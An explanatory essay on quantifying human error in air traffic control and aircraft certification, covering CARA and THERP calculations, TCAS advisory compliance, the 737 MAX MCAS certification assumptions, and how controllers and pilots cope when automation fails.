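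Gibson and Kirwan took CARA's nominal values from a database of human errors, published experiments, simulations and, where necessary, expert judgement. A "holding value" still needs data to support it. The multipliers have weaker support because the developers adapted them from other methods and had not yet checked them against incidents. When Gibson and Kirwan described CARA, EUROCONTROL was still reviewing it and had not released it for use.

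CARA has no multiplier for some of the conditions it lists, including trust in the system and unavailable equipment or degraded modes. An analyst estimating how much worse controllers perform when their equipment fails has to represent the failure through other conditions, such as time pressure and unfamiliarity.

### A worked example

The following example is illustrative, and its inputs do not describe any real tool. A conflict tool fails, and the controller has to find and solve conflicts without it. The analyst treats this as routine traffic handling, with a nominal error probability of 0.003, and then multiplies by 5 for time pressure and by 2.6 for unfamiliarity:

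0.003 × 5 × 2.6 = 0.039

A controller who would miss about one conflict in 330 under routine conditions now misses about one in 26.

The tool fails once in 10,000 sector-hours, and in 10% of failures a conflict needs action before the tool comes back, so such a conflict arises once in 100,000 sector-hours. The routine error probability gives 3 missed conflicts per 100 million sector-hours, and the adjusted one gives 39, or 13 times as many. For a provider with 50 sectors open around the clock, that is one missed conflict in about six years instead of one in about 76. Safety nets, the last automatic warnings and advisories, can still prevent a collision after a conflict is missed.

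The factor of 5 is consistent with CARA's table. The factor of 2.6 requires the analyst to judge that unfamiliarity applies at a strength of 0.084, which is oddly precise. Rounding this to 0.1 gives a factor of 2.9 and an error probability of about 0.044, so the extra precision makes little difference to the result.

The strengths themselves matter far more. The error probability ranges from about 0.009, if both conditions apply as weakly as CARA allows, to 0.66, if both apply fully. The analyst's judgement determines where the probability falls in this 75-fold range.

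The result also depends on which task the assessor chooses. Gibson and Kirwan suggest using the routine task for very simple conflicts. For a complex conflict under time pressure, the nominal value is 0.19, which already includes the time pressure. Applying the same factor for unfamiliarity raises it to about 0.49, and the provider with 50 sectors would then expect a missed conflict about every six months. An assessor who chose 0.003 would have to show that conflicts arising during a failure are simple, and there is no obvious reason to expect this.

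### The second controller

A risk calculation can treat the planner and the executive as two independent barriers only if their misses are independent. If they are, and each controller misses 3.9% of conflicts, both would miss the same conflict about 0.15% of the time, which is about 26 times less often than one controller alone.

But the two controllers use the same tool and radar picture, so they lose the tool at the same moment. If the planner hasn't flagged a conflict, the executive may take this as a sign that there isn't one. Whaley, Boring and colleagues studied errors in nuclear power plants, and argue in *Lessons Learned from Dependency Usage in HERA* (2007) that dependence between people's actions comes largely from mindset. A second person who shares the first one's mistaken picture is not an independent check. New information, such as a separate instrument reading, makes dependence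 less likely.

The usual way to allow for this comes from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a method that Swain and Guttmann published in 1983 for nuclear power plants. It has five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the probability that the second action fails given that the first one has. In the formulas, *k* is the second person's error probability if the two are independent. The table applies them to the example:

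| Dependence | Second controller's probability of a miss, given that the first has missed | With *k* = 0.039 | Both miss | Missed conflicts per 100 million sector-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 0.039 | 0.0015 | 1.5 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) / 20 | 0.087 | 0.0034 | 3.4 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) / 7 | 0.18 | 0.0069 | 6.9 |
| High | (1 + *k*) / 2 | 0.52 | 0.020 | 20 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.039 | 39 |

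Under high dependence, the second controller catches slightly less than half of what the first has missed, which roughly halves the risk. Making the second controller more reliable would barely change this, because the probability that the second controller also misses what the first missed only falls towards 0.5 as *k* approaches zero.

Two controllers' misses can be correlated even if neither controller influences the other. Suppose that nine in ten conflicts are easy, and each controller misses 0.003 of them. The rest are hard, perhaps because the aircraft are climbing at unusual rates, and each controller misses 0.363 of those. The average is still 0.039. But most of the conflicts that the first controller misses are hard, so the second controller misses about a third of them. An analyst who multiplies the two averages will underestimate the probability that both controllers miss a conflict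 by a factor of almost nine.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that each THERP dependency formula is a weighted average of the independent failure probability and certain failure. The weight on certain failure is 5% for low dependence, about 14% for moderate and 50% for high. The THERP handbook documented no basis for these weights and recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

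Yang and Park tried to estimate the weights from errors students made while operating a simplified nuclear simulator. They used students because professional operators rarely made errors on it. For eight pairs of actions, they estimated dependence of between 20% and 100%, well above what THERP calls low. I think these figures are weak evidence because each rests on only 12 to 16 trials, and both actions failed together at least once in every pair shown.

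Pairs whose errors never coincided would have given estimates of zero. The study is preliminary, and its main use for aviation is to show how little evidence supports the standard formulas.

Analysts can also overcorrect for dependence. Whaley and colleagues found that analysts often calculate a level of dependence without first asking whether the two actions are related, which makes their error probabilities too high. But the case for some dependence is strong when two controllers share a sector and have just lost the same tool. A provider that wants more credit for the second controller should give that person a separate source of information, such as a conflict alert that does not use the tool's predictions.

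### How many trials a number needs

A provider could try to replace these judgements with a test. If a controller's true error probability is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the "rule of three", by which *n* trials without a miss give 95% confidence that the error probability is below about 3/*n*.

The provider therefore needs about 1,000 trials without a miss to support a probability below 0.003, or about 1,600 trials if there is one miss. Supporting the adjusted value of 0.039 takes only about 77 trials without a miss. The Solution 53B assessment allowed the executive controller one serious misjudgement in about 3,000 flight hours, and supporting that limit would take about 9,000 flight hours without a serious misjudgement.

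The trials also have to be independent, which is hard to arrange. To reach a thousand trials, each of the nine controllers in EXE-008 would have had to face more than 100 tool failures. After the first few, they would have expected the next one, and the trials would no longer have measured how people react to a surprise. A thousand trials with nine people also provide much less evidence about controllers in general than one trial each with a thousand people.

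Simulations can still show that an assumption is badly wrong. If controllers miss three conflicts in the first 20 simulated failures, that is enough to reject an assumed miss probability of 0.003 without running another 980 trials.

### Collision avoidance advisories

Enough records exist from real flights to test the assumption about one human action, the pilot's response to a collision avoidance alert. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system, TCAS, a safety net that works independently of the controller. When another aircraft comes too close, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which instructs the pilots to climb, descend, level off or otherwise control their vertical speed. ICAO's standard model assumes that the pilot responds to a first advisory within 5 seconds and then accelerates the aircraft up or down at 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity.

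Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, compared this kind of response with a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. The data covered more than nine million flight hours and included 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds. The trade publication FlightGlobal reported that, after 8 seconds, pilots had followed only 38% of advisories correctly. They had not followed nearly 24%, and in 33% they had moved in the opposite direction. (EUROCONTROL made small corrections to its results in later editions.)

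The 8-second figures are somewhat unfair to pilots. Michalski and Drozdowski calculated that an aircraft in level flight needs 3.1 seconds at 0.25 g to reach the descent rate that a "descend" advisory calls for. A pilot who behaves exactly as the standard model assumes, with a 5-second reaction time, therefore reaches that rate at 8.1 seconds, just missing the deadline. An aircraft that is climbing when the advisory arrives takes longer and might still be climbing at 8 seconds. The radar data also updated only every 4 seconds. They therefore added a second scoring method, which allows for the reaction time and gives credit to pilots who are still changing direction.

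Slow reactions explain only part of the non-compliance. Pilots complied better with some types of advisory when the advisory lasted 12 seconds or more, but they often failed to follow climb and descend advisories correctly, however long they lasted. FlightGlobal reported correct compliance of no more than 30% for climb and descend advisories. The longer advisories may overrepresent poor responses, since a prompt manoeuvre can resolve the conflict and end the advisory early. Even so, a risk model that assumes every crew makes the standard response will underestimate the risk.

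The deviations also matter for safety, because aircraft passed each other with less vertical distance when pilots did not follow the advisory correctly. Michalski and Drozdowski did not study why pilots failed to comply, and some may have had a good reason. Training could be part of the explanation. According to the pilot survey *TCAS RA Survey*, training covers some of the less common advisories only about 30% of the time.

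In an air traffic safety argument, the risk that remains after controllers miss a conflict depends partly on whether pilots correctly follow TCAS resolution advisories. According to Airbus's summary of the EUROCONTROL findings, more than 40% of advisories were not followed correctly. An assessor who had assumed 10% would have underestimated the share of encounters without full protection by a factor of at least four. Some aircraft also fly with TCAS out of service or in a mode that gives no resolution advisories. Airbus's remedy is to change the equipment. One function prevents some unnecessary advisories, and another uses the autopilot or flight director to help the crew follow the rest.

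### Should anyone put numbers on human error?

Gibson and Kirwan argue that safety cases need to quantify human performance because they already quantify equipment performance. If an engineer can say how often a component will fail but nobody can say how often the controller will, the project cannot tell which to improve. Gibson and Kirwan accept that some specialists think human performance doesn't fit this kind of model, but they think human factors will have little influence on a quantified safety case unless somebody quantifies them.

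Gibson and Kirwan tried CARA on three real safety cases, for an aircraft landing guidance system, a display of aircraft positions for airport controllers, and a low-visibility procedure. In the landing guidance case, CARA's results were generally within a factor of ten of HEART's. This agreement is weak support for CARA because it uses HEART's formula, so the two methods can share the same mistakes. Gibson and Kirwan say that the comparison does not show that either method is reliable.

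More persuasively, the analysis drew attention to the design of displays and alarms. In CARA's table, a controller misses a visual change on a display 13% of the time, and a unique and trusted alarm 0.04% of the time. Even if both values were wrong by a factor of ten in the direction that favours the display, controllers would still miss the alarm less often, so a design team can use the comparison without trusting either number.

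The case against is strongest when a project uses a number to show that it has met an absolute target. In the worked example, the result depends on a holding value, two strengths that the analyst must judge and a dependence formula with no documented basis. CARA has no multiplier for degraded modes, the condition that the calculation is about. Its developers also say that it does not focus on errors of commission, in which a person does something wrong rather than failing to do something right. An error probability also counts only failures, so it leaves out the times when a controller spots a problem missing from the model.

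On balance, the numbers are useful for comparing designs and for finding which assumptions affect the result most. They should come with a range, and a provider should not treat one as evidence that controllers will perform that well. If the change is acceptable at 0.039 but not at 0.19, the assessors need to know much more about how controllers handle conflicts without the tool.

Later monitoring can supply some of this evidence, but slowly. The provider with 50 sectors would see about 44 tool failures a year, only about four of which would involve a conflict that needs action. Even if controllers never missed a conflict, it would take more than 17 years to collect the 77 cases needed to support an error probability below 0.039. The provider would do better to record how long controllers took to notice each of the 44 failures and whether they had to restrict traffic. These measures would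 give useful results within a year or two, and European providers can use measures like them as safety criteria if they can justify the link to risk.

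## What does aircraft certification assume about pilots?

Air traffic service providers can largely choose their own safety criteria, but the certification rules for aircraft specify how rare each grade of failure has to be. The rules are less strict about pilots. A manufacturer that meets certain conditions may assume that pilots will handle a malfunction correctly, instead of estimating how often they will mishandle it.

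For large aeroplanes, most of the argument about pilots rests on two rules in Part 25 of the US regulations. Rule 25.1309 covers equipment failures and how dangerous they are, and Rule 25.1302 covers whether crews can use the equipment safely, including when it is working properly. EASA's certification standards for large aeroplanes are close to Part 25.

### Grading a failure by its effect on the crew

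Under rule 25.1309, the manufacturer identifies what could go wrong with each system, grades the consequences, and shows that the worse ones are rarer. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the latest revision of the rule, defines three grades:

| Grade | Effect on the aeroplane and those aboard | Effect on the flight crew | How rare it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | A significant loss of safety margins or functions; possible injuries to passengers or cabin crew | Physical discomfort, or significantly more work | Remote: not expected in the life of each aeroplane, but may happen several times across a number of them |
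| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margins or functions; serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | Physical distress, or so much work that nobody can rely on the crew to do their tasks accurately or completely | Extremely remote: may happen a few times across all aeroplanes of the type |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | No separate test | Extremely improbable: not expected in the combined life of all aeroplanes of the type, and never the result of a single failure |

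Whether a failure is graded major or hazardous depends partly on how the crew copes. It can be major if it keeps them busy, but it is hazardous if it overwhelms them. The manufacturer therefore has to predict how well pilots will cope before grading a failure, and an optimistic prediction leads to a lower grade and a less demanding design requirement.

Suppose a type of aircraft will fly 50 million hours and one of its systems fails once every 100,000 hours. Crews will face this failure 500 times. If they always cope, a grade of major may be right. If they lose control once in 100 times, five aircraft will crash, and the failure should have been graded catastrophic. Even to expect fewer than one crash, the manufacturer needs crews to lose control less than once in 500 failures. By the rule of three from the previous section, supporting that claim would take about 1,500 trials without a loss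 of control, which is more than a few simulator sessions can provide.

### When the manufacturer may count on the pilots

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the conditions under which the manufacturer of the Boeing 737 MAX could assume that pilots would respond appropriately. The FAA's guidance allowed this assumption partly on the basis that the manufacturer had designed the controls and warnings to minimise crew errors. For automatic flight control systems, pilots also had to be able to counter a failure initially without exceptional skill or strength. They would normally base their corrective action on a checklist, training or basic airmanship.

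Manufacturers test these assumptions by exposing pilots to the failure in a simulator or in flight. A test pilot who knows what is about to fail could correct it almost at once, so under FAA guidance test pilots wait before responding, to allow for the time an ordinary pilot would need to recognise the problem and react.

Rule 25.1302 requires the manufacturer to show that qualified crew members, trained on the equipment, can safely perform all the tasks that go with it, both for each item individually and "in combination with other such systems and equipment." The manufacturer must also consider and mitigate the errors that crews might make. The rule would seem to apply to a failure that sets off several warnings at once.

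### MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, in redesigned housings. Boeing found that these tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). To counter this, Boeing made some aerodynamic changes and added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushed the nose back down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

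MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying manually with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but a high reading from either one was enough to activate MCAS. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. But if the high reading continued, MCAS would move the stabiliser again five seconds later, so a faulty sensor could keep activating MCAS indefinitely.

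Boeing graded the unintended operation of MCAS as major in the normal flight envelope, the ordinary range of flying conditions. According to NTSB, the grade rested on three conclusions about what would happen:

- Pilots would readily notice the movement of the trim wheel in the cockpit, the change in flight path or the extra force on the control column.
- They could return to level flight using the column alone or the stabiliser trim.
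- If the nose-down movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for it.

The runaway stabiliser procedure includes holding the column firmly, disengaging the autopilot and autothrottle if they are on, switching off the electric stabiliser trim with two cutout switches, and trimming by hand. Boeing told the NTSB that it made the same assumptions about pilots on all its models.

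After the two fatal accidents, the FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel of specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, to review how it had certified the flight controls. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes an MCAS failure condition graded hazardous, with a probability limit of one in ten million. To meet this limit, Boeing multiplied the chance of the system failing by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its flight envelope at the time, so the system itself could fail with a probability of one in ten thousand. JATR thought that the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests and did not belong in this calculation.

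### The four-second pilot

The longer pilots take to stop an unwanted nose-down movement, the further it goes. FAA flight-test guidance often assumes that a pilot takes one second to recognise a failure and three more to react. JATR found that manufacturers also seemed to use these times as a design assumption, expecting pilots in service to respond correctly within four seconds.

MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds. Boeing expected a pilot to overcome this movement without difficulty. On the accident flights, the first movement lasted nine or ten seconds, which at the same rate is about 2.5 degrees.

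A separate test of how the aircraft handled when out of trim was even less demanding. It used three seconds of stabiliser movement at the ordinary electric trim rate of 0.2 degrees per second, but an MCAS fault could move the stabiliser faster.

JATR could not find any study that supported the one-second and three-second figures. The three-second figure goes back at least to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Autopilots are now much more reliable, so a crew may not be watching closely when something fails. Under the guidance, recognition time depends on the failure, but a manufacturer has to give a specific justification only if it assumes less than one second, so it can assume exactly one second for a subtle and confusing failure without justifying it.

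### Three flights

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight and landed safely. The details below come from the NTSB, which relied on the preliminary accident reports.

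On the Lion Air accident flight, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. As the aircraft lifted its nose for take-off, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of an approaching stall, activated. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings were also lower than the first officer's. The first officer asked air traffic control what altitude the radar showed, and later asked about speed. The crew were already dealing with a stall warning and unreliable instruments before MCAS activated.

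Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, then retracted them. Over the next six minutes MCAS activated more than 20 times. The crew countered each activation until the last few, which they did not fully reverse.

The crew on the previous flight had the same 20-degree disagreement, stick shaker and conflicting readings. They countered several MCAS movements before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim, turned it back on, saw the problem return almost immediately, and turned it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. The captain said they had gone through the checklists for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes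 and a runaway stabiliser.

On the Ethiopian flight, the left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after lift-off, about 59 degrees more than the right one. The crew faced the stick shaker, disagreeing instruments and a general caution alert. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain only partly reversed the movement. When MCAS activated again, he countered the whole movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first activation. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and, judging from the flight data, used them.

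Boeing had assumed that pilots would do this. But the crew had switched off the electric trim while the nose was still trimmed down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. They could then correct the trim only by turning a wheel by hand, which JATR noted takes more force the faster the aircraft is flying and the further it is out of trim. The data show two brief electric trim movements about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that the switches were no longer in the cutout position. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again and the aircraft pitched down.

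The FAA had already tried to prevent this by giving pilots better information. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, it ordered a flight manual revision that described the effects of a faulty sensor and included instructions to move the cutout switches to the cutout position and leave them there. That order was in force four months later, when the second crew faced the fault.

### What the tests left out

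To test the hazard, Boeing moved the stabiliser in an engineering simulator as MCAS would have, and observed how pilots responded. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column become heavier. Boeing was studying the response to the movement, whatever its cause, so it did not simulate a faulty sensor. The test therefore omitted the stick shaker and the alerts about disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes that a faulty sensor would have triggered.

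In these conditions, a runaway stabiliser is fairly easy to diagnose because it is the only thing wrong. On the real flights, pilots faced several plausible problems and had to decide which checklist to start with. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for this. It compared the accidents to the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, in which a series of failure messages did not help the crew identify the blocked speed sensors that had caused them.

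Boeing analysed combinations of failures across the whole aircraft, but JATR found that for the angle-of-attack sensors it had analysed only the worst case, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives false readings. That case was already catastrophic, so Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. Nobody reassessed the less severe case, in which one sensor gives false readings, although MCAS had made it much more dangerous.

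The certification process for modified aircraft made this easier to miss because it concentrates on the parts of a design that change and the parts that the change affects. The process did not cover the sensors' effect on MCAS, since the sensors were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them. JATR recommended extending the process to include "areas affecting a change."

Boeing also changed MCAS during development, extending the original high-speed design to low speeds. Pilots then flew the hazard again in a simulator, and Boeing kept the same grade. But JATR found no documented failure or safety analysis of the software after the high-speed version. Boeing had also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than a single one, because pilots would fully restore the trim each time. If pilots restore only two degrees out of every two and a half, they will be two degrees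 out of trim after four activations. The Ethiopian captain's first correction was partial in this way.

Rule 25.1302 could have revealed some of these problems. Boeing did not identify MCAS as subject to the rule, so nobody designed human factors tests for the system. The aircraft's official certification record lists the rule without exceptions, although Boeing and the FAA applied it only in part.

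Pilots also knew less than the safety argument required. Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft operating manual around early 2016, and the FAA board that assessed training therefore did not fully understand MCAS. Boeing also assumed that MAX pilots would have experience with the previous model, but some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first officer of the Ethiopian flight was a new pilot who had gone straight to the MAX.

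The FAA might have challenged these assumptions, but it had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. It first kept safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, then delegated those too. The Boeing unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office overseeing it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. The FAA's certification organisation also had very few human factors specialists. JATR believed closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

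### Startle and surprise

Two related reactions, startle and surprise, may slow a pilot's response to a sudden failure. Startle is a brief, involuntary reaction to something like a loud noise. Surprise occurs when events don't match a person's expectations, and it can last much longer because the person has to work out what is happening before choosing what to do.

All the evidence JATR gathered indicates that four seconds is too short for many failures. In several FAA studies, general aviation pilots took many seconds, and occasionally many minutes, to recognise a malfunction and respond. These studies are only a rough guide to airline crews, who have more training and a colleague beside them.

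A NASA experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) is more relevant because its participants were active airline pilots. JATR reports that the pilots took substantially longer to respond than the FAA's guidance assumes, even when they expected the abnormal event. Surprise slows pilots down, but the standard times may be too short even for pilots who know that something is coming, as those in certification tests usually do.

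Several alerts at once make the delay worse. The NTSB cites NASA research that found competing alerts can exceed a pilot's mental capacity and narrow attention, so that the pilot responds late or deals with the wrong problem first. A stick shaker is designed to be particularly hard to ignore, and on these flights its warning was false. A pilot focused on the stall warning could easily treat a moving trim wheel as minor.

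None of this provides a better number to replace the four seconds. Response time depends on the failure, the circumstances and the pilot, so a manufacturer would have to measure it for each important failure, with all the alerts the failure sets off.

### Do trained crews usually cope?

Boeing's assumptions had a reasonable basis, since they were consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance, and similar assumptions had supported decades of increasingly safe flying. At the time of its review, JATR put the five-year worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Equipment fails more often than that, which implies that crews usually handle the failures. The Lion Air crew on the flight before the crash handled the same fault without having read about MCAS in their manual.

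But that crew did not behave as Boeing had assumed either. They let MCAS activate several times before they diagnosed it, and once reversed the correct decision before returning to it. The NTSB found that the responses on all three flights differed from one another and from the assumptions. The successful crew succeeded because they kept correcting the trim long enough to work out the cause. A safety argument could legitimately rely on such persistence, but it would need different evidence and a design that gives pilots enough time to diagnose the problem.

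The three flights show that qualified crews could fail to control a malfunction that Boeing had classified as major on the assumption that they would control it. They can't show how often crews would fail, since two came to investigators' attention because they crashed and the third because it came just before one of those crashes. The overall safety record can't show this either, since it mostly reflects older systems and failures with clearer signs.

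The tests are weak evidence because a test pilot knows which malfunction is coming and what to do about it, while an airline pilot on a routine flight expects no malfunction. JATR also pointed out that neither Boeing's test pilots nor the FAA pilots who evaluated training were representative of the pilots who would fly the aircraft. The United States required airline pilots to have 1,500 hours of experience before being hired, while some other countries had no such requirement.

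Testing a single, expected failure can show that the controls are strong enough, that the procedure works, and that recovery is physically possible. It provides little evidence about whether a crew will choose that procedure in time when three other things appear to be wrong. According to Flight Safety Foundation, Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, described this to reporters as a gap between the certification assumptions and what the crews had experienced.

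In safety engineering, an established way to reduce dependence on pilots is to remove or limit the hazard by design before relying on warnings, procedures and training. Boeing's own instructions called for this order. MCAS did not compare its two sensors, and its authority was not limited enough to contain a false activation. JATR found that Boeing had instead used pilot action as the main protection. If MCAS had compared the sensors, the two crews might never have needed to diagnose anything.

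### What has changed

By September 2019, Boeing had developed an update to MCAS with additional layers of protection. The NTSB was more concerned about the certification process, which other manufacturers were still using, and made seven recommendations to the FAA. Where manufacturers had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly to an unwanted control movement, the NTSB wanted the FAA to require them to consider all the alerts that might accompany the failure. This would apply to existing large aeroplanes as well as to the 737 MAX. The NTSB also wanted the FAA to develop reliable methods for testing assumptions about pilots and then write those methods into the rules. It also wanted aircraft to have diagnostic tools that show pilots which problem to deal with first.

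JATR's members proposed that the FAA base recognition and reaction times on scientific studies that account for surprise, and that manufacturers justify the times they use for each failure. Test pilots would then wait the full validated time before recovering. The members also wanted the FAA to re-examine every major hazard that relies mainly on crew action, in case it could be catastrophic. This second proposal addresses the weakness in the grading most directly, because the FAA would check what would happen if the crew did not respond as planned.

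Congress passed a certification reform act in 2020, and the FAA revised rule 25.1309 in 2024. Much of the revision had been proposed before the accidents. An advisory group recommended changes to the rule in 2001, and EASA adopted them in 2003. US manufacturers could keep using guidance from 1988, which JATR called "geriatric," until the FAA revised its rule.

The revised rule strengthens the argument about pilots in some respects. The aeroplane must give crews information about unsafe conditions that enables them to take corrective action "in a timely manner," a phrase the FAA added at the request of Boeing and the Canadian and Brazilian authorities. A companion rule on flight controls requires an alert when the system enters a mode that significantly changes or degrades how the aircraft handles. The regulation itself now defines the grades, including their effects on crew workload.

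The rule has become less specific about methods of analysis. The version that applied to the 737 MAX required the manufacturer's analysis to consider the warnings the crew would receive, the corrective action they would need to take and whether faults could be detected. The FAA has since moved the required methods from the rule into guidance. Manufacturers normally follow such guidance, but they can propose another way to comply.

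The FAA listed four NTSB recommendations that the 2024 revision addresses. They date from 1999, 2002 and 2014, and none is from the 2019 report on the 737 MAX. In the 2014 recommendation, the NTSB asked the FAA to ensure that manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions in their safety assessments of new technology, and the FAA responded with guidance. The revised rule itself sets no pilot response time and does not require manufacturers to test their assumptions with every alert active.

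## What happens to people when automation fails?

A controller whose conflict tool fails has to notice the failure, rebuild the traffic picture, choose an action and carry it out. Pilots go through the same steps when an autopilot or a sensor fails. On the Lion Air flight that landed safely, MCAS activated several times before the crew had completed the first two steps. The time available for all the steps is limited, so noticing the failure late leaves less time for the rest.

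Two airliners flying towards each other at the same altitude, each at 480 knots, close at 16 nautical miles a minute. If they are 60 miles apart and must stay at least 5 miles apart, the controller has just under three and a half minutes. Giving an instruction, hearing the pilot repeat it and waiting for the aircraft to move far enough might take one of those minutes, leaving less than two and a half to notice the problem, understand it and decide what to do.

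How long a controller needs to take over depends on the kind of failure. When the tool fails completely and there is a warning, as in SESAR's EXE-012 trial, the controller knows at once, and the hard part is doing the tool's work. If the tool misses a conflict without warning or gives plausible but wrong advice, the controller may not realise they need to take over.

### Noticing the failure

Before a failure, the risk is that people have too little to do. Bainbridge argued that people cannot watch closely for long when almost nothing happens. Early experiments gave mixed results on whether keeping people in manual control helps. People who controlled a simple tracking task by hand noticed a change in its behaviour sooner than people who only watched. In a simulator of a large jet, however, people who were monitoring noticed deviations in heading and pitch sooner than people who were flying.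 Flying by hand may give pilots a better feel for the aircraft but leave them less attention for the instruments.

Trust also affects how soon people notice a failure. Complacency means checking automation less than its reliability warrants. Automation bias means relying on its advice instead of looking for information oneself. Either can lead to an error of omission, in which the person does nothing because the tool gave no alert, or an error of commission, in which the person follows bad advice. Some reduction in checking is sensible, however. If a tool misses one conflict in 10,000, a controller who double-checks every conflict will find nothing wrong in the other 9,999.

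Even experienced controllers can perform worse when automation fails. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave fully qualified controllers an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft in simulated "free flight," a concept in which pilots and controllers share decisions. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had less mental workload. In a second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were worse at detecting a particular conflict with it than without it. If the aid had merely stopped helping, they would have done no worse than when working manually, so it must have changed how they looked for conflicts.

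Researchers at the University of Western Australia measured something similar in an experiment published in 2025, in which 192 participants did a simplified air traffic control task. Some participants had a tool that highlighted conflicts and near misses but left them to resolve the conflicts. Others had automation that resolved conflicts, and some had both. The automation failed only once for each participant.

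The researchers compared the other groups with participants who had only the resolving automation, which then failed:

- When the highlighting tool failed and participants had nothing else, the proportion who missed the failure was 42 percentage points higher.
- When participants had both and both failed, it was 15 points higher.
- When participants had both and only the resolving automation failed, it was 8 points lower, and participants detected the failure 23.6 seconds sooner.

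The two airliners in the example would close more than six miles in 23.6 seconds. The first result is more troubling for a tool like Solution 53B, which highlights the relevant aircraft and leaves decisions to the controller. The researchers concluded that participants had relied too much on the highlighting to direct their attention, so they were poorly placed to find a conflict that the tool had not highlighted. A designer might overlook this risk by expecting such a modest aid to keep the controller involved.

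Connections between systems can make a failure harder to trace, even after someone has noticed that something is wrong. *System Performance under Automation Degradation* (Hollnagel, Martinie and colleagues, 2011) describes a SESAR project on how failures spread between systems. It argues that closer coupling makes it harder to isolate a failure and to catch a minor malfunction before it spreads, though this was a premise of the project and not yet a finding. For example, a controller who receives a strange landing sequence might suspect the sequencing tool when the fault is in the data from another centre.

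### Rebuilding the picture

In a 2000 presentation, Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness, divided the out-of-the-loop problem into detecting that the system has failed and understanding the state it is in. A warning helps with detection but does little for understanding. The controller in the example may know immediately that the tool has stopped but not which of fifteen aircraft are going to conflict.

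The best-known experiment on this part of the problem is by Endsley and Kiris (1995). Participants did a navigation task using an expert system, which is software that recommends decisions, and had different amounts of control over those decisions. When the system failed, participants had to decide for themselves, and those with poorer situation awareness took longer. Participants who had kept more control lost less awareness, and the researchers attributed the loss mainly to a shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it. Because they measured decision time after the failure, their experiment is better evidence of how people regain situation awareness than of how they notice they have lost it.

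Something similar can happen to professionals while the tool is still working. In a US simulation with certified controllers, more automation lowered situation awareness and raised workload. The data controller, who has a planning role, also looked less at the radar display and more at the decision-support tool. Yet when expert observers saw a difference in performance, they judged it better with more automation. A controller can therefore perform well with a tool while knowing less about the traffic, and an observer who assesses only performance won't notice the reduced awareness.

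When the tool fails, the controller goes from having too little work to having too much. The controller has to keep talking to pilots while taking over the tool's search for conflicts and rebuilding a picture of the traffic that normally develops gradually. The provider may also have let more aircraft into the sector because the tool could handle them, in which case the failure leaves the controller with heavier traffic and no support. In a simulation with eight retired controllers, heavier traffic significantly reduced conflict detection only when the controllers worked without automated support. A provider that uses a tool to raise a sector's capacity therefore has to test the failure at the new traffic level or show that it can reduce traffic quickly enough.

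### Choosing an action and carrying it out

Manual skill helps once the person understands the situation. In another simulated air traffic control experiment, researchers tested how well participants could tell whether two aircraft were in conflict, then had them supervise automation that sometimes failed. Participants with better manual skill intervened faster and more accurately. But skill left much of the difference between people unexplained, so a provider can't assume that a controller who is good at finding conflicts will also be good at taking over.

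People also have to decide when to intervene. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) models the pilot as intervening when a threshold, which changes with the situation, rises above the pilot's trust in the automation. During the take-off roll, greater risk and workload raise the threshold. During taxiing, when the risk was low, a test pilot's impatience could also raise it, even though the flight test engineers saw the aircraft performing as it should. The researchers had not designed the flights to study trust and inferred it afterwards, so the model is more an interpretation than a test. It suggests that pilots may intervene even when they think the automation is safe, and that their trust isn't necessarily well founded when they don't intervene.

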